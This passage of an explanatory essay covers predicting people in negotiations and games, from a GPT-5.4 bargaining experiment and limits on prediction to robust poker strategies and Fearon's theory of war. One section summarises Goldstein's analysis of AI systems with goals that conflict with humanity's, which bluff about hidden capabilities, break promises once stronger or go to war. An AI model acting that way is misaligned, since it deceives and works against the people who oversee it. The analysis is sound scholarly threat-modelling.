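The players divided 100 points in up to three stages. The first player made an offer, the second could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first could reject that and make a final offer. Each delay cut the value of the first player's points to 60% and the second player's to 40%. If the second player rejected the final offer, both got nothing.

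If both players care only about points, reasoning backwards gives the equilibrium. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the second stage, which are also worth 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40, worth 16 after one delay. The first player should therefore open by offering 16.

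Hardly anyone played the equilibrium. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to the AI. They proposed an equal split 27 times out of 130 when facing a person and 9 times when facing the AI. GPT-5.4 didn't play the equilibrium either, and opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases.

People's responses to unequal offers hardly depended on who made them. They accepted 85% of offers below 50 points from other people and 86% from the AI. Rejecting 40 points could not earn the second player more, since even winning all 100 in the next stage would have been worth only 40 to them. Yet people rejected about one in seven of the AI's unequal offers, nearly all of them for 40 points. An opponent model that treats people as maximising their earnings, as many language models tend to, would not have predicted any of those refusals.

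In the third group, an AI agent's earnings could determine what another participant was paid. Acceptance of unequal offers rose to 98%, while opening offers to the AI stayed at about 38 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that people accepted to avoid hurting someone else. But participants were told only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, and had to infer that the same applied to others. Some may have believed that they were protecting their own money.

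An AI that bargains for a shop or a landlord earns money for someone, so a model fitted to how people treat a machine that earns nothing for anyone might predict too many refusals.

People made slightly lower offers when they knew they were facing an AI, but that knowledge may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.4 may also have responded differently from a human opponent, and participants had ten rounds to notice. Separating the two effects would require a group that faced the same AI without knowing it was an AI. Each group also had only 26 people, and several decisions by one person are weaker evidence than the same number of decisions by different people.

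Other experiments found stronger reactions, according to Fu and colleagues' review. Erlei's team found that many people preferred a human opponent even when that cost them money. Borthakur's team found that people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Shen and Jin found that people moved less in their counteroffers to an algorithm, because they assumed its offers were better informed. In a study by Chen and Huang, people negotiated wholesale prices with AI suppliers, and most results resembled those between people. However, the AI suppliers got higher prices when the human retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not chat.

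These findings could help a system designer adjust a forecast of how people respond to an AI on average, but they are much less useful for predicting how a particular person will respond. GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds and made almost everyone the same offer, so it never tried to learn who would refuse 40 points. Each participant answered an opening offer about five times, so researchers could still use the data to check whether someone who refused once was likely to refuse again.

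## Limits that better models may not remove

Better models, or more answers and offers from each person, would probably improve many of the predictions described so far. Some philosophers and economists have argued that certain choices would stay unpredictable even then. Such a limit in principle would hold for any predictor, however much it knew and however fast it calculated.

### People who want to defy the prediction

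People who find out what someone expects them to do may do something else, and they can find out without being told. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the example of an insurer that refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver can tell that the insurer expects him to crash, so he may drive more carefully and prove the prediction wrong. An AI negotiator's offers also reveal its estimates. If Maria's system won't go below €300 for her bicycle, Tom can infer that it predicts he will pay that much.

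The usual remedy is to keep the prediction secret. The philosopher Scriven argued that secrecy is sometimes not enough. In his argument, a person has at least two options and cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option she gets. She knows all the information the predictor has about her, and she can work out everything that follows from it before she has to choose. If the information implies that she will turn left, she will turn right. It therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all. The predictor can't solve this by reversing the prediction, because she can work out the reversal too.

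Scriven uses an experiment to argue that people can defy an announced prediction, even one made by a psychologist who knew everything about them. Someone with no special knowledge guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven does the opposite. Each random guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is less than one in 1,000, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one such prediction.

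*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) replies that Scriven's main argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the "avoider", who wants to defy his prediction, can both finish their calculations. The predictor's failure shows a limit in principle only if he had enough time and computing power to finish, and the avoider must finish to know which prediction to defy. But each must work through the other's calculations. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other has. A predictor with three hours can predict an avoider with two, and an avoider with four hours can defy that predictor, but no pair of times lets both finish.

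Scriven's argument needs a case in which the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations about each other, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think one exists. Without such a case, a powerful enough predictor can predict any given avoider, and a powerful enough avoider can defy any given predictor. It doesn't follow that some avoider can defy all predictors, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all others. Scriven could instead assume an avoider with no limit on calculation. But then the predictor could be unlimited too, and neither might ever stop. Lewis and Richardson deny that such endless calculation is possible even in principle.

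Their reply assumes that the predictor can get complete information and can always add more computing power than the avoider has, and that the avoider doesn't simply toss a coin. Under those assumptions, the reply seems right, and Scriven's limit depends on each side's resources rather than holding in principle.

An AI system has a large advantage over an unaided person in such a contest, because she can't repeat its calculations and may not know what data it has about her. More data helps the system only as long as she doesn't have the same data, and more computing power helps whichever side has it. Hiding the prediction achieves little against someone who can reconstruct it, so the system has to hide its data or its method. Scriven advises a predictor with secret data to save it until there is a lot to gain, because acting on it may reveal it. He also suggests that the person trying to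 avoid prediction could employ observers to study her own behaviour. Today she could ask a similar language model to predict what she will do.

Few people care mainly about being unpredictable, though. A poker player deciding whether to bluff or a general deciding where to send troops may, but Tom mostly wants a cheap bicycle.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster who has to publish can sometimes allow for the effect of publication. Scriven discusses a result by Herbert Simon, who showed that this is possible for some predictions about groups, such as election forecasts. Suppose a candidate would get 53% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. She loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%, because some supporters decide that she doesn't need their votes. A forecast of 53% would be wrong, since she would get only 51.5%. If the forecast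 were 52%, she would lose one point and get 52%, as predicted.

Scriven points out that this fails if voters react suddenly. Suppose the candidate would get 53% of the vote, but loses four percentage points as soon as a published forecast has her winning. Any published forecast above 50% then leaves her with 49%, while any other leaves her with 53%, so no published figure can be right. More data and computing power can't change that, but an unpublished forecast of 53% would be correct.

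An AI system could try the same adjustment with one person, by looking for an offer she would still accept after seeing what the offer implies about her. It would need to know how she in particular reacts to that, and it will usually have far less evidence about her reactions than a pollster has about an electorate's.

Some predictions come true because people learn of them. A negotiating system that predicts hostility and opens with a threat may well get a hostile reply. Its record would then overstate how well it understands people.

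### Players who learn about each other

Prediction can fail even when nobody wants to be unpredictable. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001), the players only want to win prizes in a game called matching pennies. Players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. If every prize is a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Neither can predict the other's next choice, but both can predict the odds, which is all that Foster and Young require of a good prediction.

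They then replace the dollar with four prizes (an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the pennies fall), and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. The two play every day and try to learn how likely the other is to play heads or tails. Suppose A sees a pattern in B's choices, predicts tails, and so plays tails for certain. If B is good at predicting A, she will expect this and play heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

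A perfectly rational player randomises only when she expects exactly the same payoff from both options. Suppose B values the coke at 1.2 and the chips at 1, and loses 1 whenever she has to buy A a prize. She is then indifferent only if she thinks A will play heads with probability 10/21, about 47.6%. If she estimates 48%, tails is slightly better, so she will play tails for certain. Her estimate depends on a finite record of past choices, while the value she puts on each prize could be any number within some range. The chance that her estimate exactly equals the probability that would make her indifferent is therefore zero, so at least one player must be predicting badly.

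This simple version covers players who think only about today's game. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, under these conditions:

- The game is close to a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every option some chance.
- Small random differences in the payoffs arise once, before play begins, and each player knows only their own.
- Both players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from past moves.

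For almost all such payoffs, it is then certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the average squared error never falls to zero. The abstract of Foster and Young's preprint claims that serious errors occur in almost every period, but the published version claims this only for some positive fraction of periods.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier shown that rational players learn to predict each other if each gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. According to Foster and Young, John Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet. For example, A and B might each assume that the other plays heads with some fixed probability. Acting on that assumption, each would play heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, so both assumptions would be false.

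The theorem holds even when the record of moves is endless and the players reason perfectly, so neither more moves to learn from nor more computing power would help. Information from outside the game might help, because the theorem covers only learning from moves. It would not apply to an AI system that had also read B's messages about her favourite snacks.

An observer who keeps predictions secret and stays out of the game is also in a better position to predict, because the players can't react to the predictions. Foster and Young note that average behaviour may look regular from outside. If both players use fictitious play, basing their choices on each other's past moves, the long-run frequencies in matching pennies approach the equilibrium, though the players may never learn to predict each other.

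The theorem is a limit in principle, but it applies to perfectly rational players, which people are not. In the example above, B would lose less than 0.01 per game by tossing a coin when she estimates 48%. If she doesn't mind that loss, she can randomise, and the argument no longer works. The theorem also requires only that one of the players fail to predict the other. An AI system could therefore predict a person's habits well while she predicts its moves badly. Two very capable AI systems bargaining with each other would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

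### Small causes with large effects

Even someone who doesn't want to defy anyone may be hard to predict, because a small event can change what she does. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) compares the problem to weather forecasting. Forecasters have few measurements relative to the complexity of the atmosphere, and the effects of any measurement errors grow the further ahead they forecast.

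Suppose, for illustration, that the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 64%. A forecast that starts with an error of 1% is then useful for six days. Halving the initial error adds only one day, and adding ten days would take measurements about 1,000 times as precise. More data and computing power help, but each extra day takes more of them than the last. Keeping the forecast secret makes no difference, because the weather does not react to forecasts.

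The same paper quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible, which would explain why Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

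Forecasts over short periods can still be good when errors grow with time. Weather forecasts for the next few days are useful, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year. An AI negotiator usually needs to predict only the next reply. A system advising a government in a crisis has a harder task if it must predict a long series of moves, each depending on the one before.

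It is also unclear how well the comparison fits individual people. The paper suggests only that similar considerations could apply to human societies, and it does not measure how quickly errors grow in predictions of a person's choices. Some choices are probably very stable. For example, a man who has bought the same newspaper for 20 years will probably buy it tomorrow, even if small details of his morning change.

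### Thousands of facts about each family

Even without chaos, a predictor may lack the facts that matter. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American families would turn out. The teams had 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families with a child born around 2000. Researchers had collected the data between the child's birth and age 9 by interviewing parents, teachers and children, visiting homes and testing the children.

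The teams had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect.

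The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age 9.

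A better algorithm would probably not have improved the predictions much. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best ones were to the actual outcomes, and combining them helped little. All the teams also did badly on the same few families, usually those with unusual outcomes.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) divides the average squared error of such predictions into two parts. Suppose two children have identical records at age 9 and later earn grade averages of 2 and 4. The best single prediction is 3, which misses each child by 1 and has an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 3.5 for both has an average squared error of 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better algorithm or data from more families could remove. The remaining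 1 is irreducible error, which no method can remove without different information about the children.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what information was missing, and deliberately included many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A boy they call Charles had average grades of 1.75, when the prediction was 3.15. That term he had attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother eventually noticed, and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella lost her father after the last measurements the teams could use, and she later dropped out of school. The interviewers did not find a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

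Irreducible error depends on what the researchers recorded and when, so despite its name, more detailed or more recent data could in principle reduce it. A daily record could have shown that Charles had moved to the basement, and a prediction made one month ahead instead of six years ahead leaves less time for an unforeseen event such as a parent's death. A more detailed record may also reveal causes for some of the noise in people's repeated survey answers.

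Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. Keeping a prediction secret affects its accuracy only if someone would otherwise act on it. For example, if Bella's school had known that she was at risk and helped her, the prediction might have turned out wrong because the help worked.

The Challenge is only indirect evidence about decisions. Eviction depends on a landlord as well as a tenant, and predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead is very different from predicting a buyer's next offer. The Challenge also took place in 2017, before today's language models existed.

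### How far present systems are from the limits

Even if these limits are real, people and current AI systems may be far from reaching them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* supports this view with results from the Good Judgment Project, a contest organised by Tetlock. Participants forecast events such as whether Robert Mugabe would stop being president of Zimbabwe by a certain date. The best, known as superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

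The contest measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always giving a 50% chance scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, so greater skill had at least tripled how far ahead people could forecast with a given accuracy. According to the 2016 paper, AI could go further, perhaps even mastering fields that are too hard for people.

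A prediction can also be useful without being very accurate, because the alternative is often a person's guess. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that using a machine-learning model instead of judges for bail decisions could reduce the number of people held before trial by 40% without increasing crime.

This is a strong case for better forecasts of public events and of large numbers of similar decisions, but a weaker one for forecasts of what a private person will do in an unfamiliar situation. Stafford reports that Dokyun Lee also doubts whether language models capture the causes of behaviour, which they would need to do to predict it in new conditions. Lee adds that predictions are most valuable in new situations, where there are no data to test them against.

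That objection is too strong for groups, since Manning and Horton tested their simulated players on games nobody had played before. It is harder to answer for individuals. A designer can't check in advance how well a model predicts what a woman will do in her first salary negotiation, and by the time she decides, the system has already acted on its prediction.

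## How an unreliable prediction changes the best strategy

A negotiator who can't check a prediction in advance can still choose a strategy that allows for error. How much to allow depends on how large the error may be and how much harm a mistake would do. In simple cases, the negotiator can calculate the best strategy exactly.

### Making one offer

Suppose a proposer has 100 points to split with a responder and can make only one offer. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The proposer's system predicts that the responder's reservation value, the least she will accept, is 30. The error in this prediction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, so the true value is within *s* points of 30 about two-thirds of the time.

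If the proposer offers *x*, the expected return is

(100 − x) × Φ((x − 30) / s)

where the first part is what the proposer keeps and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the chance that the responder accepts. A higher offer raises that chance but leaves the proposer with less.

| Error (s) | Best offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected return | Return from offering 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
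| 0 | 30 | 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 39.0 | 96% | 58.8 | 35 |
| 10 | 43.5 | 91% | 51.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 45.9 | 79% | 42.6 | 35 |

The last column shows the expected return for a proposer who treats the prediction as certain and offers 30. The responder refuses that offer half the time, so the expected return is 35 however small the error is. A proposer who allows for an error of 20 therefore earns more on average than one who ignores an error of 5.

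The proposer needs only a rough idea of the size of the error. A proposer who assumes an error of 10 when it is really 20 will offer 43.5 instead of 45.9, and earn only 0.2 points less on average.

Bias can reduce the return much more. Suppose the error is 10, but the system's predictions for people like this responder are 15 points too low, so her reservation value is centred on 45 instead of the predicted 30. The offer of 43.5 then returns 24.9 on average, while the best offer, 56.6, would have returned 38.1. This bias lowers the return by 13 points, while doubling a known error from 10 to 20 lowers it by 9. A bias of 5 points would have lowered it by less than 2.

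The loss also depends on the direction of the error. If the prediction had been 15 points too high, the proposer would have lost 9 points by being too generous, instead of 13 by being refused too often. Language models that overestimate people's rationality are likely to err on the low side, where the loss is larger, because they predict that people will accept any offer above zero.

In the same calculation, suppose responders' reservation values have a standard deviation of 20 and the system has only the average to work with. Its best offer then returns 42.6 points on average. If the system explained as much of this variation as the digital twins in Twin-2K-500 explained in survey answers, the average return would rise by about 0.3 points. It would rise to about 49 if the system explained as much as that dataset's test-retest ceiling allows. With today's twins, the proposer would gain far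 more by allowing for prediction error (about 8 points) than by using the individual predictions.

### Playing against someone who may anticipate you

The responder in this example doesn't try to exploit the proposer's strategy, but an opponent in a game may. Suppose Maria and Tom play rock-paper-scissors for €1 a round. Maria's opponent model predicts that Tom will play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average gain of €0.25 a round. Rock would break even and scissors would lose €0.25, so her best response is to play paper every round. If Tom anticipates this and plays scissors, she loses €1 every round.

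Playing paper every time is therefore worthwhile only if the model is right more than 80% of the time. Maria could reduce the risk by playing paper in a random third of the rounds and using her equilibrium strategy (each option with equal probability) in the rest. Her gain and her greatest possible loss would both fall by two-thirds, but she can do better than this simple mixture.

| Maria's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss at worst |
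|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | €0 | €0 |
| Simple mixture: paper 5/9, rock 2/9, scissors 2/9 | €0.08 | €0.33 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | €0.17 | €0.33 |
| Always paper | €0.25 | €1 |

The third strategy earns twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk. It drops scissors, her worst option if Tom plays as she expects, and keeps rock, which beats the scissors Tom would use against her paper.

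Not every game allows this improvement. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) shows that in matching pennies, where each player has only two options, no compromise beats a simple mixture of the best response and the equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent who plays one option with certainty, each extra cent the player could gain from a correct prediction adds a cent to the possible loss from a wrong one.

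### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a way to find good compromises in much larger games. In its example, a player knows an old version of a poker program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The other 25% could be anything. The player therefore solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model, here the old version, with probability *p* (0.75 in this example) and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the player most. The player's Nash equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

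For Maria's game with *p* = 0.75, the method gives the strategy in the third row of the table, which is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This earns her an average of at least €0.04 a round, whatever Tom does when he departs from the model, while always playing paper could lose her an average of €0.06. If *p* is below two-thirds, the method gives the equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is above eight-ninths, it gives paper every time.

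Johanson and colleagues proved that no other strategy with the same limit on its losses earns more against the model. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed choosing the best strategy within such a limit, but its method was practical only for small games such as rock-paper-scissors.

Johanson and colleagues tested their method on two-player Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes. They typically used 5 million hands to model an opponent, computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response to the model, and played each against eight programs. They chose *p* so that the restricted response could lose at most about 100 units a hand in a simplified version of the game. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units a hand.

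This table gives the winnings per hand against the modelled opponent and, after the slash, the average against the other seven.

| Modelled opponent | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Approximate equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |

The best responses did very well against the opponents they were designed for and badly against the others. Even A60, a weak program that the equilibrium strategy beat easily, won against every best response designed for a different opponent.

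The restricted responses kept part of the gain and still made a small profit on average against the other programs, though less than the equilibrium strategy did. A player who suspects that the opponent is PsOpti4 will do better on average with the best response than with the equilibrium strategy only if the suspicion is at least 69% likely to be right, assuming the other seven programs are equally likely otherwise. The threshold for the restricted response is 31%.

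Even a slightly wrong model reduced the best response's winnings. S1399 and S1239 are nearly identical programs, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted responses won 105 and 111.

In a final test, an adaptive program learned over a 1,000-hand match which of four of these strategies worked best. Against two unfamiliar programs from a poker competition, it did better than the equilibrium strategy when its options were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. This is encouraging for a negotiator who has data on several types of people but has never met the one across the table. However, the test involved only programs, playing a game with a clear winner and loser.

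### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response limits how much a player can lose by relying on a wrong model, but it still risks some loss. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, developed methods that sometimes let a player exploit an opponent without risking a lower average payoff than an equilibrium strategy guarantees. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the methods rely on "gifts", which are mistakes that lower the opponent's average payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running total of the value of these gifts and deviates from equilibrium only when the possible loss is no greater than that total.

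Tom's preference for rock isn't a gift, because he breaks even on average against Maria's equilibrium strategy however he plays. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, she therefore can't exploit him without risk. If the rules also let Tom pass and pay her €1, and he did so, she would be €1 better off than her equilibrium strategy guarantees. She could then play paper in the next round, because at worst he would play scissors and she would lose that €1.

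A lucky win does not count as a gift. If Maria gambled whenever luck put her ahead, an opponent who anticipated this could push her average below zero, because her lucky wins would no longer offset her unlucky losses.

The gift method also protects against an opponent who manipulates the model. Tom could play rock often in the first few rounds to tempt Maria into playing paper. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, warn that existing methods of exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to this kind of deception. If Maria risks only her gifts, the deception can't reduce her average below what equilibrium play guarantees.

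In a large game such as full-scale poker, players can usually compute only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini adapt the method to this case, but the adapted version guarantees only the worst-case result of the approximate strategy. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) describes opponent modelling as still quite limited in its effectiveness in games with hidden information.

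Negotiations aren't zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a minimum payoff. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a similar compromise for such games, based on how confident the player is in the prediction and how much risk she will tolerate.

The 100-point split shows how useful a compromise can be. Suppose the error is 10 and the proposer isn't sure whether the responder's reservation value is centred on 30 or 45. Offering 50 instead of 43.5 lowers the expected return by only 2.6 points if the centre is 30 and raises it by 9.7 points if the centre is 45. The higher offer is better if there is at least a 21% chance that the centre is 45.

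### How private information can cause war

A government making an offer in a crisis has a similar problem, except that a refusal may lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon assumes that the states can divide what they are fighting over and that they don't enjoy gambling.

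The range can disappear if the states disagree about their chances. If both are sure of winning, each will demand at least $80. But Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, however complex the situation. If two states disagree, at least one must have private information, for example about its weapons or its resolve (its willingness to bear the costs of war). He argues that they don't share this information because each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or resolve, so the other has little reason to believe what it says.

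Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B $20 or only $5. B will accept $30 if its cost is $20, but will hold out for $45 if its cost is $5. If A offers $45, B will accept in either case and A will keep $55. If A offers $30, it will keep $70 if B's cost is high but will have to fight if it is low, and war is worth only $30 to A. If there is a 70% chance that B's cost is high, offering $30 gives A an average of $58, which is more than the $55 it would keep by offering $45. A's best offer is therefore $30, even though it leads to war 30% of the time.

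A makes no mistake here, and its probabilities can be perfectly calibrated. B can't solve the problem by saying its cost is low, because B would gain $15 from being believed even if its cost were high.

A more confident prediction can make war more likely. If A thought there was only a 60% chance that B's cost was high, it would offer $45 and there would be no war. At 70%, A would make a riskier offer, with a 30% chance of war. At 90%, that chance falls to 10%. The risk disappears only if the prediction becomes nearly certain, or if A cares enough about avoiding war to pay for the safer offer.

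*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance plays a part in whether war breaks out. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, the same offer leads to peace seven times and war three times, and A can't tell the cases apart beforehand.

### Could AI and humanity go to war?

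The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers future AI systems that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and pursue goals that conflict with people's. In his version of the model, the harm from war is the share of resources it destroys. If war destroys 20% and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 out of 100 from fighting, so both would do better with a peaceful split that gives each more than 40.

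The two sides can be somewhat overconfident and still agree. If each puts its own chance of winning at 60%, each will demand 48, and a deal is still barely possible. At 65%, each will demand 52, and no deal is possible.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially likely between people and AI. A score on a test of AI capabilities doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, there has been no earlier war of this kind, and researchers have little insight into how AI systems plan. He argues that these difficulties could lead the two sides to disagree, rather than just leave them equally uncertain, because AI systems may analyse evidence differently, people may be overconfident because they see AI as a mere tool, and both sides may bluff.

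Fearon's argument partly undermines this reply. Goldstein says war could occur even if both sides play their optimal strategies, but under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, only private information can explain a disagreement between rational sides. Bluffing about hidden capabilities fits that definition. Human overconfidence could still cause a war, but not one between two rational sides.

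Goldstein's second cause of war would remain even if both sides could predict each other perfectly. Suppose there are 100 units to divide now and another 100 later, and that humanity's chance of winning a war will fall from 90% to 10% as AI improves. If the winner of a war now takes both amounts, minus 20%, attacking now is worth 144 to humanity. Keeping the peace is worth at most 108, because even if the AI side gives up everything now, it will need to offer only 8 later. Both sides would prefer a deal in which humanity gets 150 in total to war, but the AI side can't guarantee it will keep its promise once it is stronger.

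The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build advanced AI. It also treats commitment problems like this one as a greater danger than private information. If that is right, better measurement of AI capabilities, which Goldstein proposes, would address only the smaller part of the risk. He also proposes limiting how fast AI improves, which would make the shift in power smaller.

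Goldstein's third concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the best response only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. People often base that prediction on shared conventions, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a river. Goldstein argues that many of these conventions would not work with an opponent that may have no civilians or territory.

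AI systems have no government to fight a war or make a treaty, so some objections concern whether there would be two sides at all. Goldstein answers that they could develop a government, or could fight without a state, as rebels do in a civil war. Bargaining with many separate systems would still be harder, since a deal with one might not bind the rest.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* accepts the bargaining model but is more hopeful, finding it plausible that AI systems would compromise with people because most social scientists regard war as costly. Goldstein agrees that most conflicts end without war, so they disagree about how often bargaining would fail, and no one has data on that.

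His argument also applies only while the two sides have comparable power. He acknowledges that a vastly stronger AI would have little to lose by fighting and so little reason to bargain. He also expects AI to improve rapidly, so the bargaining model may apply only briefly.

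## Poker, Diplomacy and Overcooked

Researchers have tested AI systems with and against people in games where the best strategy depends on what others do. A poker program beat professionals without any model of how people play. But programs trained in a similar way did badly with people in Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen, and in Diplomacy, where seven players make and break alliances.

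### Poker without a model of the opponents

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play) and used no records of human games.

Pluribus began by playing at random. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It kept a running total of these differences, called regrets, and chose actions with higher regret more often. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors this way plays rock and loses to paper. Scissors would have won and paper would have tied, so the program adds 2 to its regret for scissors and 1 for paper, and will favour scissors next. Its opponent, also a copy of the program, then learns to answer with rock.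 In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies used during training approaches an equilibrium strategy.

This training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud-computing prices of the time. During real games, Pluribus improved on the trained strategy by searching ahead, and neither the training nor the search depended on who its opponents were. The search allowed for players changing their style later in the hand by letting each simulated player choose among four strategies: the original and three versions that favored folding, calling or raising. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that its bets would not give its cards away.

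In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, or $4.80 if the big blind were $100. Brown and Sandholm consider that a very high win rate, but the standard error was 25 thousandths, so the true advantage could be much smaller. In a second test, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

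In the main test, each player kept the same alias for all 12 days, so the professionals could look for patterns in Pluribus's play. Its results stayed fairly steady, which suggests they found no weakness to exploit. Pluribus did not look for patterns in the professionals' play. According to Brown and Sandholm, existing methods of learning an opponent's weaknesses need too many hands to compete with people in a game this large, and using them would usually have made Pluribus exploitable.

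An equilibrium strategy often wins at two-player poker because the opponent makes mistakes, but the minimum result it guarantees with two players is not guaranteed with six. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player chooses a point from a different arrangement, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Pluribus's training method might not have found an equilibrium with six players, so the evidence that its strategy works is that it won.

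Self-play can produce a strategy that people can beat, even in a game with only two sides. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players, but people learned to beat the programs as they gained experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest that people could do this because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium strategy.

An unfamiliar style doesn't hurt a poker player and may even help. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes how Libratus, an earlier two-player program, beat champions in 2017 with very large bets that were not part of top-level play at the time. But when two players must cooperate, an unfamiliar style can hurt both.

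### Expecting a partner like oneself

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains this difference with two small games. In the first, a program and a person are rivals. The program assumes the person will play perfectly and chooses the option that guarantees it at least 3 points. When the person makes a mistake, the program gets 7. In the second game, both receive the same payoff. The program chooses the option that will earn 8 points if the person plays perfectly. When the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result.

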